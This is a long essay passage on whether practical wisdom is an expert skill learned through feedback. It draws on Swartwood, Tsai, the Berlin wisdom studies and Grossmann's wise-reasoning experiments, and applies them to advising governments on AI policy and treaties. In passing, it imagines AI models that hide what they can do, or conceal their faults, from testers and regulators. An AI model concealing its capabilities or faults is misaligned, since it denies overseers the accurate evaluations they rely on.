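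Another reply, based on a reading of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, is that perhaps we all start with the right responses and become wise by paying attention to them. For example, anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels compassion. Swartwood objects that even if people start with the same responses, they extend them to new situations in different ways, and we can't determine which way is right from the responses alone. Swartwood also argues that we have no obvious way to separate responses we were born with from those we picked up from our families. The legislator voting on AI diagnosis can feel compassion both for patients whom a machine misdiagnoses and for patients who get no diagnosis at all, so she can't decide how to vote by compassion alone.

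The most promising reply that Swartwood rejects is that people can learn by making their judgments consistent. If drunk driving is wrong because it puts people at unnecessary risk, then so is texting while driving. Someone who had never thought about texting while driving can learn that it is wrong this way, without waiting for an accident.

Swartwood uses the case of James to show why consistency is not a sufficient test. James is a well-brought-up young man who feels torn when panhandlers ask him for money, because he sympathizes with them but also wants to spend the money on himself and his family. Over years of working with the public, he comes to think that people in general do not rely on themselves enough, and by the time he is old, the requests no longer trouble him. He has learned nothing new about panhandlers and could not state any argument that changed his mind. His views are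 more consistent now that the conflict is gone, so by that test alone he has made progress, but they may well be worse.

The same thing can easily happen to people who work on AI. Suppose Clara joins an AI company hoping to make its systems safer, with serious doubts about whether anyone should build them. Six years later her doubts are gone, but she can't name a fact or argument that removed them. Or suppose she joins a campaign against AI with some hope for the technology, and loses that hope in the same way. In either case her opinions have become more coherent, and she will probably think she has matured.

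### Feedback on how we decide

According to Swartwood, these replies all fail because they ultimately rely on our own or other people's reactions to conduct. He concludes that a person trying to become wise needs a more independent check, one she would have reason to trust even if it went against the verdicts she already accepts. He thinks we can find it by looking at how people reach decisions. Some ways of reaching decisions tend to produce good ones and others bad ones, and we can learn which are which without first settling what to do in the case in front of us.

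For example, if you discover that you hold an opinion only because your friends expect you to, you have a reason to reconsider it, whatever it is. The same is true if you looked only for evidence on one side, or never imagined what your decision would be like for the people it affects. You can examine your experiences too. A loving relationship may teach you something about the value of other people, whereas years of serving rude customers may only have worn you down. James could ask whether his job was a good place to learn what panhandlers need. Clara could ask whether she would have changed her mind if her salary and her friends had come from somewhere else. Honest answers might come the same evening and, like much useful feedback, might be unwelcome.

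But a person's upbringing could give her wrong ideas about good methods as easily as about good conduct. Swartwood imagines a woman whose culture predicts the success of marriages from the stars and the flight of birds. Applying these methods more strictly will not improve her predictions. He replies that she might instead think about what makes any method a good one, decide that it should give specific predictions that hold up to repeated observation, and switch to methods that do. He believes a similar, though not identical, process can make people wise.

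The difference between the two processes matters more than he acknowledges. The woman can correct her methods because she can see whether marriages succeed or fail. A man who gives up his career to care for his mother cannot check his decision this way, because nothing he later observes will settle whether he should have done it.

Swartwood's reply is stronger if lessons about method come from areas where people can check the answers. Doctors who look only for evidence that supports their first guess often turn out to be wrong, and there is no reason to think the habit becomes harmless when they turn to ethics. But we mostly learn what to avoid this way, and two people who avoid every known error can still disagree about what to do. Swartwood admits that knowing good methods is not enough, and that a person must also compare cases as Gandhi did. On how much weight to give empathy, he says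 only that we need a good reason to discount it when other people's well-being is at stake. This is sensible, but someone with a harsh upbringing might not see why.

He also concedes that all reasoning starts from inherited standards, and compares improving them to rebuilding a boat at sea. Whether that is good enough depends on what makes a decision right. On Swartwood's account, feedback is reliable if it helps a person find decisions that would survive appropriate reflection. If surviving such reflection is all that makes a decision right, then someone who reflects well is getting feedback on whether her decisions are right. If being right requires something more, she could reflect perfectly and still decide wrongly, and Jacobson's question remains.

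Swartwood needs to show only that some people with a decent upbringing have a significant chance of becoming wise, and he accepts that reflection may never undo a bad upbringing. He makes a good case that people with a decent upbringing can become less parochial, but his evidence that some of them could become reliably good at hard decisions is weaker.

Another doubt is whether mere reflection can change a person's gut reactions. Swartwood answers with Kahneman's example of a young platoon commander who has never seen combat but tenses up in a narrowing ravine because his instructors taught him that such places suit an ambush. So people can acquire intuitions from words, but this lesson was useful only because earlier soldiers had walked into ambushes. An adviser on AI can learn in the same way from people who have regulated nuclear power or new drugs, to the extent that AI resembles those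 things, but nobody can teach her the warning signs of a disaster that has never happened.

### Gandhi's monkeys

Matt Stichter raises a related objection. He says that living well is such a broad and vague goal that it is hard to tell whether we are getting closer to it, and that feedback on a change in our priorities may take a long time. In his later paper, Swartwood answers that Critical Reflection, the method Gandhi used to defend killing the maimed calf, can itself supply feedback.

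Besides the calf, Gandhi had a problem with monkeys, which were threatening to destroy the fruit and vegetables at his ashram. He had found no effective way to stop them without violence. He said he was considering killing them if it became unavoidable, and received outraged letters from people who had heard false rumors that he had already had them shot. One critic proposed the principle that we should do as few things as possible, to avoid causing harm, and that where we cannot avoid it altogether, it is better to benefit from harm other people do than to do it ourselves.

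Gandhi tested the principle on other cases. Farmers cannot avoid killing insects and small animals, so a devotee of nonviolence would have to give up farming but could go on eating what farmers grew. Likewise, he could not kill a snake but could get somebody else to do it. Gandhi found this absurd and rejected the principle. He learned that it was wrong by thinking about these cases, without waiting to see how a life based on it would turn out.

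Comparing one case with another gives feedback too. Gandhi likened killing the calf to a surgeon's use of the knife, since both aim to relieve suffering. His critics replied that nobody would kill a human being just for being ill. Gandhi answered that this comparison left out the important fact that the calf was dying in terrible pain. He said he would see no violence in ending the life of a friend who was unconscious, in agony and past help. Each side had to say which differences between the cases mattered, and could discover that it had overlooked one.

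The argument about the snake applies to AI almost unchanged. Suppose the prime minister of the country that buys most of its AI from abroad decides to stay out of the slowdown treaty. She proposes instead to ban the country's one AI company from training dangerous models, but to keep buying such models from foreign companies. She might feel that this would make her country blameless. Her adviser could ask whether paying someone else to take a risk is really better than taking it oneself. If she cannot find a relevant difference, she has learned within an hour that what she called caution was partly a way of avoiding blame. She may find one, such as the foreign companies having better safety staff, but then she has to check whether that is true.

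Gandhi's conclusion about the monkeys also depended on facts. On his principle, the community could use the least harmful method that worked, provided gentler methods had failed and the community needed the fruit to live. Swartwood says that Critical Reflection improves our beliefs about what we ought to do, and that we need other ways of finding out how the world works. Gandhi could check these facts by trying gentler methods and counting the fruit, but the prime minister cannot easily find out whether her purchases will make a catastrophe more likely.

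### Tsai's reply

Tsai calls the argument from missing feedback the Feedback Objection, and challenges both the claim that every expert skill needs sufficient feedback and the claim that wisdom does not get it. According to Swartwood, Tsai argues that some fields have experts even though the signs are unreliable, so feedback may not be strictly necessary. He also argues that we can break the goal of living well into a hierarchy of smaller goals and get adequate feedback on those.

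Experts in such fields would be counterexamples. But where signs are unreliable and results unclear, it is hard to establish that anyone is an expert. Swartwood makes a safer point: people need clear and immediate feedback to begin learning a skill, but they often have to learn from slower and more ambiguous feedback to become expert at a complex one. Teachers and doctors do this. For example, a teacher may not find out for years whether her pupils learned to think for themselves. But she has hundreds of pupils, and she began with simpler tasks, such as getting a class to understand fractions, where she could see at once whether she had succeeded. People who judge AI's long-run effects don't have hundreds of cases, and it is not obvious what the simpler tasks would be.

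Breaking the goal into smaller ones is more helpful. A person who wants to live well also wants to keep her friends and do worthwhile work, and she can tell if her friends stop calling. Similarly, a government that wants AI to go well can try to reduce wrong diagnoses, find jobs for people whom AI has put out of work, and prevent criminals from using AI to make weapons. It can find out to some extent whether it is succeeding at each. But we need all-things-considered judgment most when the smaller goals conflict, and we cannot learn from success at each of them how much of one goal to give up for another. A list of goals drawn up in the 2020s may also omit whatever turns out to matter most.

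Tsai adds that virtue can have the same ultimate goal as wisdom, which is to live a good life. If that goal is too vague for wisdom to be a skill, it is also too vague for virtue to be one, so either both are skills or neither is. This is awkward for Jacobson, who thinks people can become skilled at kindness. He could answer that a kind person also has the more immediate goal of helping the person in front of her, and can often see whether she has succeeded.

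### The feedback people get on AI

Even if Swartwood and Tsai are right about ordinary life, someone who wants to become a good judge of whether AI will go well needs something to learn from. The final outcome will come only once, and late, but in the meantime she can learn from forecasts whose dates have passed, incidents in which AI systems cause harm or nearly do, and the results of policy decisions.

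Forecasts provide the clearest feedback. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by December will know in January whether it did, and she can make hundreds of such forecasts in a few years. This comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so it probably does train people to predict what will happen over the next year or two. There is little reason to expect the skill to extend much further. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to how worried they were about the long run.

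Forecasts help less than one might hope in choosing what to do. A minister deciding whether to sign a treaty needs one forecast of what will happen if her country signs and another of what will happen if it doesn't. Her country will do only one, so nobody can ever score the other forecast. People can still practice by comparing similar countries where one signed and the other didn't, but the countries will differ in other ways too.

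Incidents provide richer feedback. Suppose a hospital discovers that its diagnostic system misses a cancer in young women because its training data included few of them. Investigators can trace the fault step by step, and a regulator who studies fifty reports of such investigations might begin to recognize a badly tested system much as a fire commander recognizes a dangerous fire. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice abnormal cases as a mark of real expertise, and studying incidents seems a good way to acquire it. This would train people to predict failures and decide how to prevent them.

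But the people who learn from incidents rarely see a fair sample. Newspapers report failures more often than systems that work, and companies may hide their near misses. It is also unclear whether we can learn about large accidents from small ones. If a catastrophe would come from a system that could conceal its faults, then experience with fifty systems that could not is a poor guide. A regulator might even wrongly conclude from those fifty that faults always come to light in time.

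Policy decisions are the closest practice for judging whether AI will go well, because they involve predictions, values and choices together. But they are few and slow, and many other things affect the results. If a country bans AI diagnosis for two years and deaths fall, the ban may not be the cause.

Having few decisions to learn from is a serious problem even when their results are clear. Suppose an adviser tends to distrust treaties written by the leading country, and this instinct proves right in seven cases out of ten. An instinct with only a 50 percent chance of being right each time would do at least that well about one time in six. If hers were right in 28 cases out of 40, the chance of such an instinct doing as well would be less than 1 percent. An adviser might see 40 treaties of all kinds in her career, but probably no more than three or four about advanced AI. So she has to learn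 mostly from other treaties and guess how far the lessons apply to AI.

She can do better with smaller decisions. Many schools have to decide whether to use AI tutors, and many cities whether to allow driverless taxis, and she can see the results within a year or two. Swartwood recommends similar practice for ordinary life. A person who dreads a hard conversation can first rehearse it with a friend, as chess players prepare for tournaments with games that don't count. In Klein's "premortem", another form of rehearsal, a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. This may reveal a weakness in a treaty before anyone signs it, although the members can list only the disasters they can imagine.

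None of these sources directly shows which outcomes are good. For that, people have to rely mainly on Critical Reflection, and they have plenty of experience to reflect on. One example is the earlier question of whether it would be good if AI did most of the work and everybody lived comfortably on a state income. Some people, such as retired people and heirs to fortunes, have always been able to live without working, and we can ask which of them lived well and why. If we think a retired woman who looks after her grandchildren and sings in a choir has a good life, then paid work is not essential to one. Comfort is not enough, though, if we think a rich man who has never been of use to anybody has missed something. Somebody who thought through many such cases, and listened to people who disagreed, could become noticeably better than most of us at judging which outcomes are good. But retired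 people and heirs live among others who work, so their lives are a less reliable guide to a country where hardly anybody does.

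## What the Berlin studies of wisdom measured

If practice and reflection make some people better at judging how to live, psychologists should be able to measure the difference. The first large research program to try was the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development from the 1980s onward. They asked people to talk about difficult problems in the lives of imaginary characters and scored the answers.

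### Wisdom as expertise about life

*Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000), an overview of the program, defines wisdom as expertise in the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning knowledge and judgment about what human life is like and how to plan, manage and understand a good one. Such an expert knows how people change as they age, what they owe one another, how culture shapes them, and how little anyone knows, even about herself. Most research on expertise had dealt with well-defined subjects such as physics and chess, and Baltes and Staudinger accept that life is not well defined.

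The Berlin group's definition of wisdom resembles the expert skill model, and both come out of the same psychological research. But Swartwood defines wisdom by success in identifying what one ought to do, whereas the Berlin group defines it as a body of knowledge and judgment. A person can display this by talking, and someone who talks well about life may still decide badly. Baltes and Staudinger themselves say that no single method can fully capture wisdom.

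### From a spoken answer to a score

*Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes the interview in enough detail for other researchers to repeat it. Participants first practice thinking aloud while they multiply 24 by 36, name 20 animals and plan a dinner party for eight. The interviewer tells them that the real problems, like the dinner party, don't necessarily have a right answer.

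One of the problems is about Joyce, a 60-year-old widow. She has just earned a degree in business management and opened her own business when she hears that her son has been left with two small children to care for. She could give up the business and live with him, or help him pay for child care. Participants say what Joyce should do and consider, and what else they would need to know. The interviewer does not answer their questions, because the researchers only want to see which ones they ask. The interviewer speaks only to prompt participants who have been silent for more than ten seconds.

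The researchers transcribe the recording and give it to ten trained raters, two for each of five criteria. With Joyce's problem, the raters would look for the following:

- **Factual knowledge.** Does the participant know what small children need, and how much work a new business takes?
- **Procedural knowledge.** Does she know how to go about such a decision, for instance how Joyce could raise the subject with her son, or what to do if the first plan fails?
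- **Lifespan contextualism.** Does she consider Joyce's age, her past, her other relationships and the society she lives in?
- **Value relativism.** Does she see that Joyce may care more about her work, or about her family, than the participant would?
- **Recognition and management of uncertainty.** Does she allow for what she doesn't know and what nobody can foresee, and suggest ways of dealing with it?

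Experts of every kind, including chess masters, need the first two, knowledge of facts and of methods. Baltes and Staudinger consider the other three specific to wisdom. They add that value relativism does not mean all values are equally good, and that wisdom includes a concern for virtue and the common good.

Each rater marks the answer from 1 to 7 for how closely it matches an ideal answer on one criterion. In *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance* (1997), a study of 125 people in the Berlin area, Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes trained raters for about six hours per criterion, until rater and trainer agreed about a set of practice answers. A participant's wisdom score is the average of all the marks. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it does well on all five criteria, for example by scoring above 5 on each.

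### A weak answer and a strong one

Baltes and Staudinger illustrate the scoring with a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. In the weak answer, the participant calls the idea crazy and says that marrying at 15 would be utterly wrong and supporting the girl would be irresponsible. In the strong answer, the participant says that marriage is generally not a good thing for girls of 15, but that some cases are not average. The girl might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture or historical period. The participant adds that one should think about how to talk to the girl and about her emotional state.

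The second answer shows more knowledge of how lives vary, and most people would probably rather go to the second participant for advice. But only the first participant said what to do. Someone who told every 15-year-old who asked that she should not get married would nearly always be right, but would get low marks in these studies.

A defender of the scoring can say that the second participant would reach the same verdict as the first in ordinary cases and a better one in unusual cases. The second participant might also persuade the girl, who is unlikely to listen to someone who calls her crazy. These are good reasons to prefer the second answer. But the raters don't score whether the advice is right, and nobody can find out how the girl fared, because she is imaginary.

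Raters judge mainly which considerations a participant mentions and how she handles them, and two people can handle the same considerations equally well and reach opposite conclusions. The raters don't ignore truth altogether, since a participant with false beliefs about teenagers would presumably lose marks for factual knowledge.

### Who scores well

Baltes and Staudinger report that when adults retook the test within 12 months, their first and second scores had correlations of .65 to .94. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first scores predicted the second exactly, and 0 that they were no guide. The test therefore measures something fairly stable, but that alone does not make it a test of wisdom. Scores on the five criteria are also related, with correlations of .50 to .77, so people who do well on one usually do well on the others.

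Better evidence comes from comparing the raters' scores with laypeople's judgments of how wise the answers were. Staudinger and colleagues report a correlation of .79. The five criteria therefore come close to what ordinary people think a wise answer sounds like, though the correlation doesn't show that ordinary people are right.

Very few people score high on the Berlin test. In *Looking Beyond Linear* (2022), a study of wisdom and well-being, participants averaged 2.33, and the highest total was 5.1. Nobody scored above 4.5 for procedural knowledge, so nobody in the study was wise by the rule that requires more than 5 on every criterion.

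The Berlin researchers looked for wise people among clinical psychologists, who spend their working lives on other people's problems. The psychologists did better than people of similar age and education in other professions, but they averaged only 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Baltes and Staudinger call this slightly above the scale's mean value, although the midpoint is 4. The average was well short of expert level, as they had predicted.

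The sort of person who becomes a psychologist might have done well anyway, so the researchers also measured intelligence and personality. Professional specialization by itself still explained 15 percent of the variation in scores, more than any other factor did. This is some evidence that people can acquire what the test measures by working at it, as a defender of the expert skill model would expect. It is not conclusive, because people were not randomly assigned to professions, and the personality measures may miss whatever draws someone to become a psychologist.

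Clinical psychologists may also score well because they learn to ask about a client's circumstances, accept that her values may differ from theirs and avoid telling her what to do. These habits earn marks on the Berlin criteria whether or not clients get better. Given what Ericsson reports about psychotherapy, the psychologists may have learned to talk about problems in a particular way without learning to solve them. Baltes and Staudinger similarly worried that psychologists might be scoring well because other psychologists had devised the theory. They responded by testing people from other professions whom a panel had nominated as wise, and these people did at least as well.

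### Age, intelligence and company

The scores of 533 people aged 20 to 89, from four studies, showed no trend with age between about 25 and 75. They may fall after that, when mental abilities decline more generally. Another study found that people gain most of this knowledge between about 15 and 25. This partly supports Aristotle's view that wisdom takes time, but the average person stops improving on this test at about the age when he would have expected improvement to start. Baltes and Staudinger conclude that living longer is not enough. They found some evidence that older people with the right sort of experience are more likely than younger people to be among the top fifth of scorers, and they predict that the "world record" holder may be someone in their 60s.

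The flat line is only weak evidence that people do not grow wiser with age, because the researchers compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow the same people as they grew older. If the 70-year-olds had less schooling than the 30-year-olds, they may have become wiser with age and still scored no higher.

The study of 125 people in Berlin also compared the test with 33 measures of intelligence, personality and qualities in between, such as creativity and thinking style. Ten of the measures together predicted 40 percent of the variance in wisdom scores, and none predicted more than 18 percent alone. Intelligence and personality each explained only 2 percent of the variance beyond what the other groups of measures explained, while creativity and thinking style together explained 15 percent. (This is separate from the 15 percent for professional specialization.) The thinking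 styles that best predicted a high score were a liking for comparing and evaluating issues and a willingness to go beyond existing rules and tolerate ambiguity.

So the test measures more than intelligence. After the researchers accounted for all 33 measures, a person's answers to some of the wisdom problems explained a further 19 percent of the variance in her answers to the others. They take this as a sign that wisdom is distinct from the qualities psychologists already measured, but it could also be that some people are better than others at talking to an interviewer about a stranger's life. The same raters also read each participant's answers to all three problems, so any quirks in their marking would make the answers look more alike.

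In the most encouraging study, researchers changed what people did before they answered. Some discussed the problem with someone close to them and then had time to think about the discussion alone. Others held an imaginary conversation about it with a person of their choice. Both groups scored nearly one standard deviation higher than people who simply answered, enough to lift an average participant above about five in six of the others. Judith Glück writes in a chapter of the textbook *Psychology of Human Thought* that ten minutes of imaginary conversation was enough, but a real discussion helped only if people then had a few minutes to reflect.

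Baltes and Staudinger take this to support their view that wisdom belongs to cultures and groups and that individuals alone are only "weak" carriers of it. The result also fits Ballantyne's advice that people should work together on questions outside their own fields. An adviser writing a memo about an AI treaty could talk it over with a colleague and then go for a walk. But we know only that such a conversation leads people to mention more of what the raters look for. If the colleague shared all the adviser's prejudices, the memo might become richer without being any better.

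### Ardelt's critique and the Berlin reply

In 2004 the sociologist Monika Ardelt argued that the Berlin researchers should have tested whether people were wise, not what they knew about wisdom. She saw wisdom as a quality of character that combines a deep desire to understand life, a willingness to look at things, including oneself, from several perspectives, and compassionate love for others. In her view, people acquire these qualities by going through difficulties of their own and being changed by them, not by reading or watching other people live.

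Suppose a novelist who has written ten books about families gives an excellent answer about Joyce and her grandchildren, but he has not called his own daughter in years. On Ardelt's view, he knows a lot about wisdom but is not wise. The Berlin raters would not learn this about him, because interviewers do not ask participants about their own lives.

Baltes and his colleague Ute Kunzmann replied the same year in *The Two Faces of Wisdom* (2004), which says there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. One, which owes most to Western philosophy, treats it as expert knowledge, judgment and advice about difficult and uncertain matters. Another, closer to Asian religious traditions, looks for wisdom in wise people and the things they produce. Baltes and Kunzmann think wise people only approximate wisdom, which is an ideal. This is why the Berlin group could study wisdom in proverbs. The group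 gave people a problem and asked them to choose between, for example, "when there is no wind, grab the oars" and a proverb in favor of waiting.

Baltes and Kunzmann also deny that they reduced wisdom to "cold" cognition. They say their research shows that emotion, motivation and social life are among wisdom's causes, accompaniments and effects. The evidence partly supports them, since Glück reports that people with high Berlin scores tend to be more open to new experience and more concerned with supporting others. But this is only a tendency, and the novelist would keep his high score however he treated his daughter.

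Ardelt and the Berlin group disagree less on the main point than they seem to. The Berlin group agrees that it measures knowledge and judgment. Baltes and Staudinger had already written in 2000 that there was almost no evidence about how this knowledge affects behavior, and they asked whether people who excel at the test manage their own lives any better. They were also considering a sixth criterion, for whether a person means to use her wisdom for the good of others as well as herself. Ardelt was therefore right that a high score doesn't show that a person lives wisely.

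Her objection matters less to anyone who wants advice about AI, because a neglectful father can still write a good memo for a prime minister. Staudinger later distinguished general wisdom, which concerns life and other people's problems, from personal wisdom, which concerns one's own, because some people have much more general wisdom than personal wisdom. An adviser mostly needs general wisdom, but she also needs personal wisdom when her own interests are involved, for instance if giving the right advice would mean losing a job with an AI company. The Berlin test is not designed to predict what she would do in that situation.

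### Glück on what the tests can measure

Glück, who has worked with both kinds of test, doesn't fully side with either. Ardelt measures wisdom by asking people in a questionnaire how far they agree with 39 statements, such as that they sometimes feel real compassion for everyone. Glück points out that the answers reflect who people think they are. A wise person knows how hard it is to sort out her own feelings, so she might only half agree that she is good at it, while a less wise person agrees completely. The people with the highest scores may therefore be those most certain that they are wise. Answers to a questionnaire are also easy to fake.

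The results in *Looking Beyond Linear* fit this suspicion. Participants averaged 2.33 out of 7 on the Berlin test and 4.85 out of 7 on Ardelt's questionnaire, in which they rated themselves. The two scales measure different things, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but participants described themselves as fairly wise and did not seem wise to trained raters.

Glück thinks that answers in people's own words are much harder to fake, as long as participants don't know the criteria. But she agrees with Ardelt that it may be easier to talk wisely about a suicidal friend than to act wisely when the friend calls. Acting wisely takes emotional balance and compassion, which researchers can't infer from what someone says about an imaginary case. She leaves open how best to measure wisdom but suggests that a good test might have to combine both methods.

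Glück, König and colleagues (2013) compared the Berlin test with three questionnaires in *How to measure wisdom* and warned that the choice of test matters a great deal. For example, scores on the Berlin test stay level through most of adult life, scores on Ardelt's questionnaire are highest in middle age, and scores on one measure of wise reasoning keep rising into people's 90s. Glück's plausible explanation is that the tests emphasize different parts of wisdom, some of which improve with age while others decline. Whether a study finds that older people are wiser therefore depends on which test it uses.

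*The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022) goes further, concluding that psychologists still lack a comprehensive measure that predicts wise behavior in real life. People show wisdom in rare, difficult and upsetting situations, which researchers cannot reproduce in an interview room. The review *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels* (2021) objects that tests like the Berlin one tend to equate wisdom with cognitive ability and do not evaluate whether the solutions people propose are good for society. This criticism is especially relevant to AI because a government seeking advice on it wants a solution that is good for society.

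### A Berlin question about AI

Each Berlin problem is about one person or one family, and participants plan for the next few years of somebody's life. Baltes and Staudinger think the same five criteria could be applied to other things, including state constitutions, so they might not object to a problem about AI policy. But the clinical psychologists' advantage seems to have come largely from their work with problems like those on the test. If so, an expert on family troubles would have no such advantage with a treaty. Later researchers on wise reasoning gave people political conflicts to discuss, which are somewhat closer to AI policy.

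Suppose, then, that we write a problem in the Berlin style: "A prime minister has a month to decide whether her country should join a treaty to slow the development of the most capable AI models. What should she do and consider? What additional information is needed?" The criterion that seems most useful here is the recognition and management of uncertainty. In the original, the ideal participant knows that human judgment is limited, that each of us sees only part of the situation and that nobody can fully know the future, and she has ways of coping with this. For the treaty, we could instruct the raters as follows:

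> A participant earns a high mark if she separates what nobody knows about AI from what she merely doesn't know herself, works out which unknowns would change the decision, proposes a plan that would still be reasonable if her best guess were wrong, and says what news should make the government change it.

A participant who says the country should stay out because the AI companies know what they are doing would get a 1. One who says that experts disagree and nobody can predict the future, but that the country should obviously join, might get a 3 or a 4, because she mentions uncertainty but doesn't let it affect her advice.

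Ruth gets a 7. She says she doesn't know whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, but engineers could tell the prime minister, who should ask them first because the treaty is useless if cheating is easy. Because nobody knows whether the next generation of models will be dangerous, Ruth advises joining for one year and leaving if any major signatory refuses inspections.

Omar also gets a 7. He lists the same unknowns and wants to hear from the engineers too. But he advises staying out for now, paying for independent tests of new models, and joining if two of those tests show that a model has hidden what it can do.

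Ruth and Omar give opposite advice because she thinks the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is one in five, and he thinks it is one in a thousand. They can't both be right, and the difference might matter more than everything else in their answers. But the raters have no reason to mark either of them down, since both admit they might be wrong and plan for it, and the participant who got a 1 could turn out to have given the best advice.

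A high mark would still show that a person can tell which unknowns matter and has thought about what to do if she is mistaken. Swartwood thinks people can learn to recognize good methods like these, and the success of Tetlock's foxes suggests that similar habits help people predict. But Tetlock compared styles of thinking with what later happened, while the Berlin researchers compared scores with other tests, age, profession, and reputation. Their results give us no reason to think that Ruth's probabilities are calibrated, or that she ranks the outcomes better than others do.

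An answer could also earn the mark for doubt without any check on whether the amount of doubt is right. Someone who said in 2026 that nobody could know whether AI would ever reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad would sound modest, even though AI systems had reached it the year before. The Brier score gets worse with too much doubt as well as too little, so we could ask Ruth to give a probability for each unknown that will be settled within a year or two. This would help with the engineers' question about inspections, but not with the chance of a catastrophe.

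A government that used the test to choose advisers would also risk picking people who had studied the criteria, which have been in print for decades. Glück's point that open answers are hard to fake applies only to people who don't know the criteria. Candidates could learn to list the unknowns and recommend a review after 12 months. Officials already write many memos like that, some of them to avoid blame for a decision.

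Finally, it is not clear who could rate the answers. Six hours of training is enough for the Berlin problems because the raters have been teenagers, had families and known people in despair. To rate answers about the treaty, they would need to know whether a participant had described a real uncertainty or had just not read the news. We could recruit AI researchers, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would disagree about whether Omar's one in a thousand was recklessly low or sensible. If we trained raters until they agreed, as the Berlin group did, we would first have to decide which of them was right. Choosing only raters who already agreed would mean measuring how closely participants shared the raters' opinions.

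## What wise-reasoning research shows about judging large uncertain futures

Ruth and Omar could both earn top marks because the Berlin method does not check anyone's predictions. Newer research by Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and his colleagues might do better. They study wise reasoning, which means admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other viewpoints, expecting change and looking for balance. The Berlin group mostly studied who has expert knowledge about life, whereas Grossmann's group studies when people reason wisely and how they could do it more often. It has asked people about conflicts between groups and about an election. If people who reason wisely about such things also predicted them better, that would be a strong reason to consult wise people about AI.

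### How researchers score wise reasoning

In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues asked people to remember a recent argument or irritating encounter and write at least a paragraph about the thoughts it brought to mind. Two raters then looked for five themes: intellectual humility, recognition that things may change, consideration of other people's perspectives, search for compromise, and search for a way to resolve the conflict.

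The raters scored each theme from 1 to 5. Suppose a head teacher writes about a quarrel with a colleague over whether to buy an AI tutor. If she never mentions his point of view, she gets a 1 for perspectives. If she writes "I suppose he has his reasons", she probably gets a 2, because she mentions his view without describing it in any depth. She would get a 4 if she also explained that he once lost a job to software and fears that the pupils who most need a teacher will get a screen. She would need at least two passages like that to get a 5.

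The raters agreed closely, but they rarely gave a 3 or a 5, and most marks were near the bottom of the scale. The marks depend on how many relevant things a writer mentions and how fully she describes them. Nobody asks the colleague what he is afraid of, so a head teacher who had completely misread him could still get the 4.

### Other people's problems and one's own

*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) tested whether people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, as King Solomon is said to have done. Half of its 104 participants, all students in romantic relationships, imagined that their own partner had been unfaithful, and the other half imagined that their best friend's partner had. The students then rated, for example, how important it was to have more information and how much they had considered other people's perspectives. They also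 described the different ways things might turn out, and judges counted these.

The students who thought about a friend's problem scored more than one standard deviation higher than those who thought about their own. Whose problem they considered accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in scores, a large effect.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, Grossmann and Kross told some of them to think about the infidelity from a distance, using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". For example, a student called Maria would ask herself why Maria was feeling this way. Students who thought about their own relationship like this scored about as high as those who thought about a friend's. A third experiment, with 469 American adults and a story about betrayal by a friend or relative, gave similar results. People aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely than people aged 20 to 40,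 either about themselves or about someone close to them.

The effects became smaller each time. The gap between reasoning about one's own problems and other people's accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the second experiment and 5 percent in the third, while the benefit of distance fell from 6 percent to 1.5 percent. The third experiment used a different story and recruited people online for 50 cents each, so we can't tell which change mattered. In all three, people mostly rated their own thinking, and the problems were hypothetical.

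These results are still useful to a government choosing advisers. Grossmann and Kross suggest that people who appoint advisers should consider whether the candidates' own interests are involved. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company is thinking about her own problem when she advises on a treaty that would slow the company down. A retired diplomat with no shares is better placed, though AI could still affect his pension, his grandchildren and perhaps his survival. Every adviser has a stake in the future of AI, but she can pretend it is someone else's problem, for instance by writing her memo as if for the prime minister of another country.

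There is some evidence that distance helps with public questions as well as private ones. Before the 2008 presidential election in the United States, Kross and Grossmann asked people to think about how society would change if their candidate lost. Those who took a distanced view showed more humility and were more likely to recognize that circumstances change. Of these experiments, this one is the most like asking someone about the future of AI. The researchers scored only the reasoning, though they could also have compared the expectations of the losing candidate's supporters with what happened over the next four years.

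### Training people with a diary

If wisdom is a skill, practice should improve it. The diary experiments in *Training for Wisdom* tested this. In the first, 149 people in Ontario, most of them students, kept a diary for four weeks. On days when they had a notable social experience, they described it and their thoughts about it. Half wrote about themselves in the third person ("Chris thinks") and half in the first person ("I think"). The researchers scored how each person reasoned about a new conflict before and after the four weeks.

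Only the third-person group improved, with gains in humility, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a resolution. It did not improve significantly in recognizing that things may change, which is probably the theme most relevant to prediction. The evidence is also weaker than this suggests, because the two groups' scores did not differ significantly at the end of the month. The researchers based their claim on how much each group had changed.

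The second experiment lasted a week, included 406 Americans and Canadians, and added a third group that received no instructions about pronouns. All three groups improved, but the third-person group gained about twice as much as the others, and this time on all five themes. Its final scores were also significantly higher, although the difference accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. Grossmann and colleagues call the effects small to moderate, say they need independent replication before people can be confident in them, and ask whether the training would help with political conflicts or financial decisions.

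A defender of the expert skill model can still take some encouragement from this. Jacobson doubted that people can learn to decide well, all things considered, without feedback on their decisions. Nobody told these diarists whether they had handled their quarrels well, yet they improved by changing how they looked at the quarrels. This roughly fits Swartwood's claim that people can learn from examining their methods. But the improvement in their method was small, and the experiments did not measure whether their decisions got better.

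### How much one person's score varies

An expert has to be reliably good, so we need to know whether the same people reason wisely from one occasion to the next.

In the month-long diary experiment, scores on the two occasions correlated at .48, so someone who scored well above average the first time would, on average, score only about half as far above it the second time. Half of the participants had practiced distancing in between, which may have lowered the correlation a little. Scores on the Berlin test were steadier, but that test used imaginary problems, and people's own quarrels differ far more from month to month.

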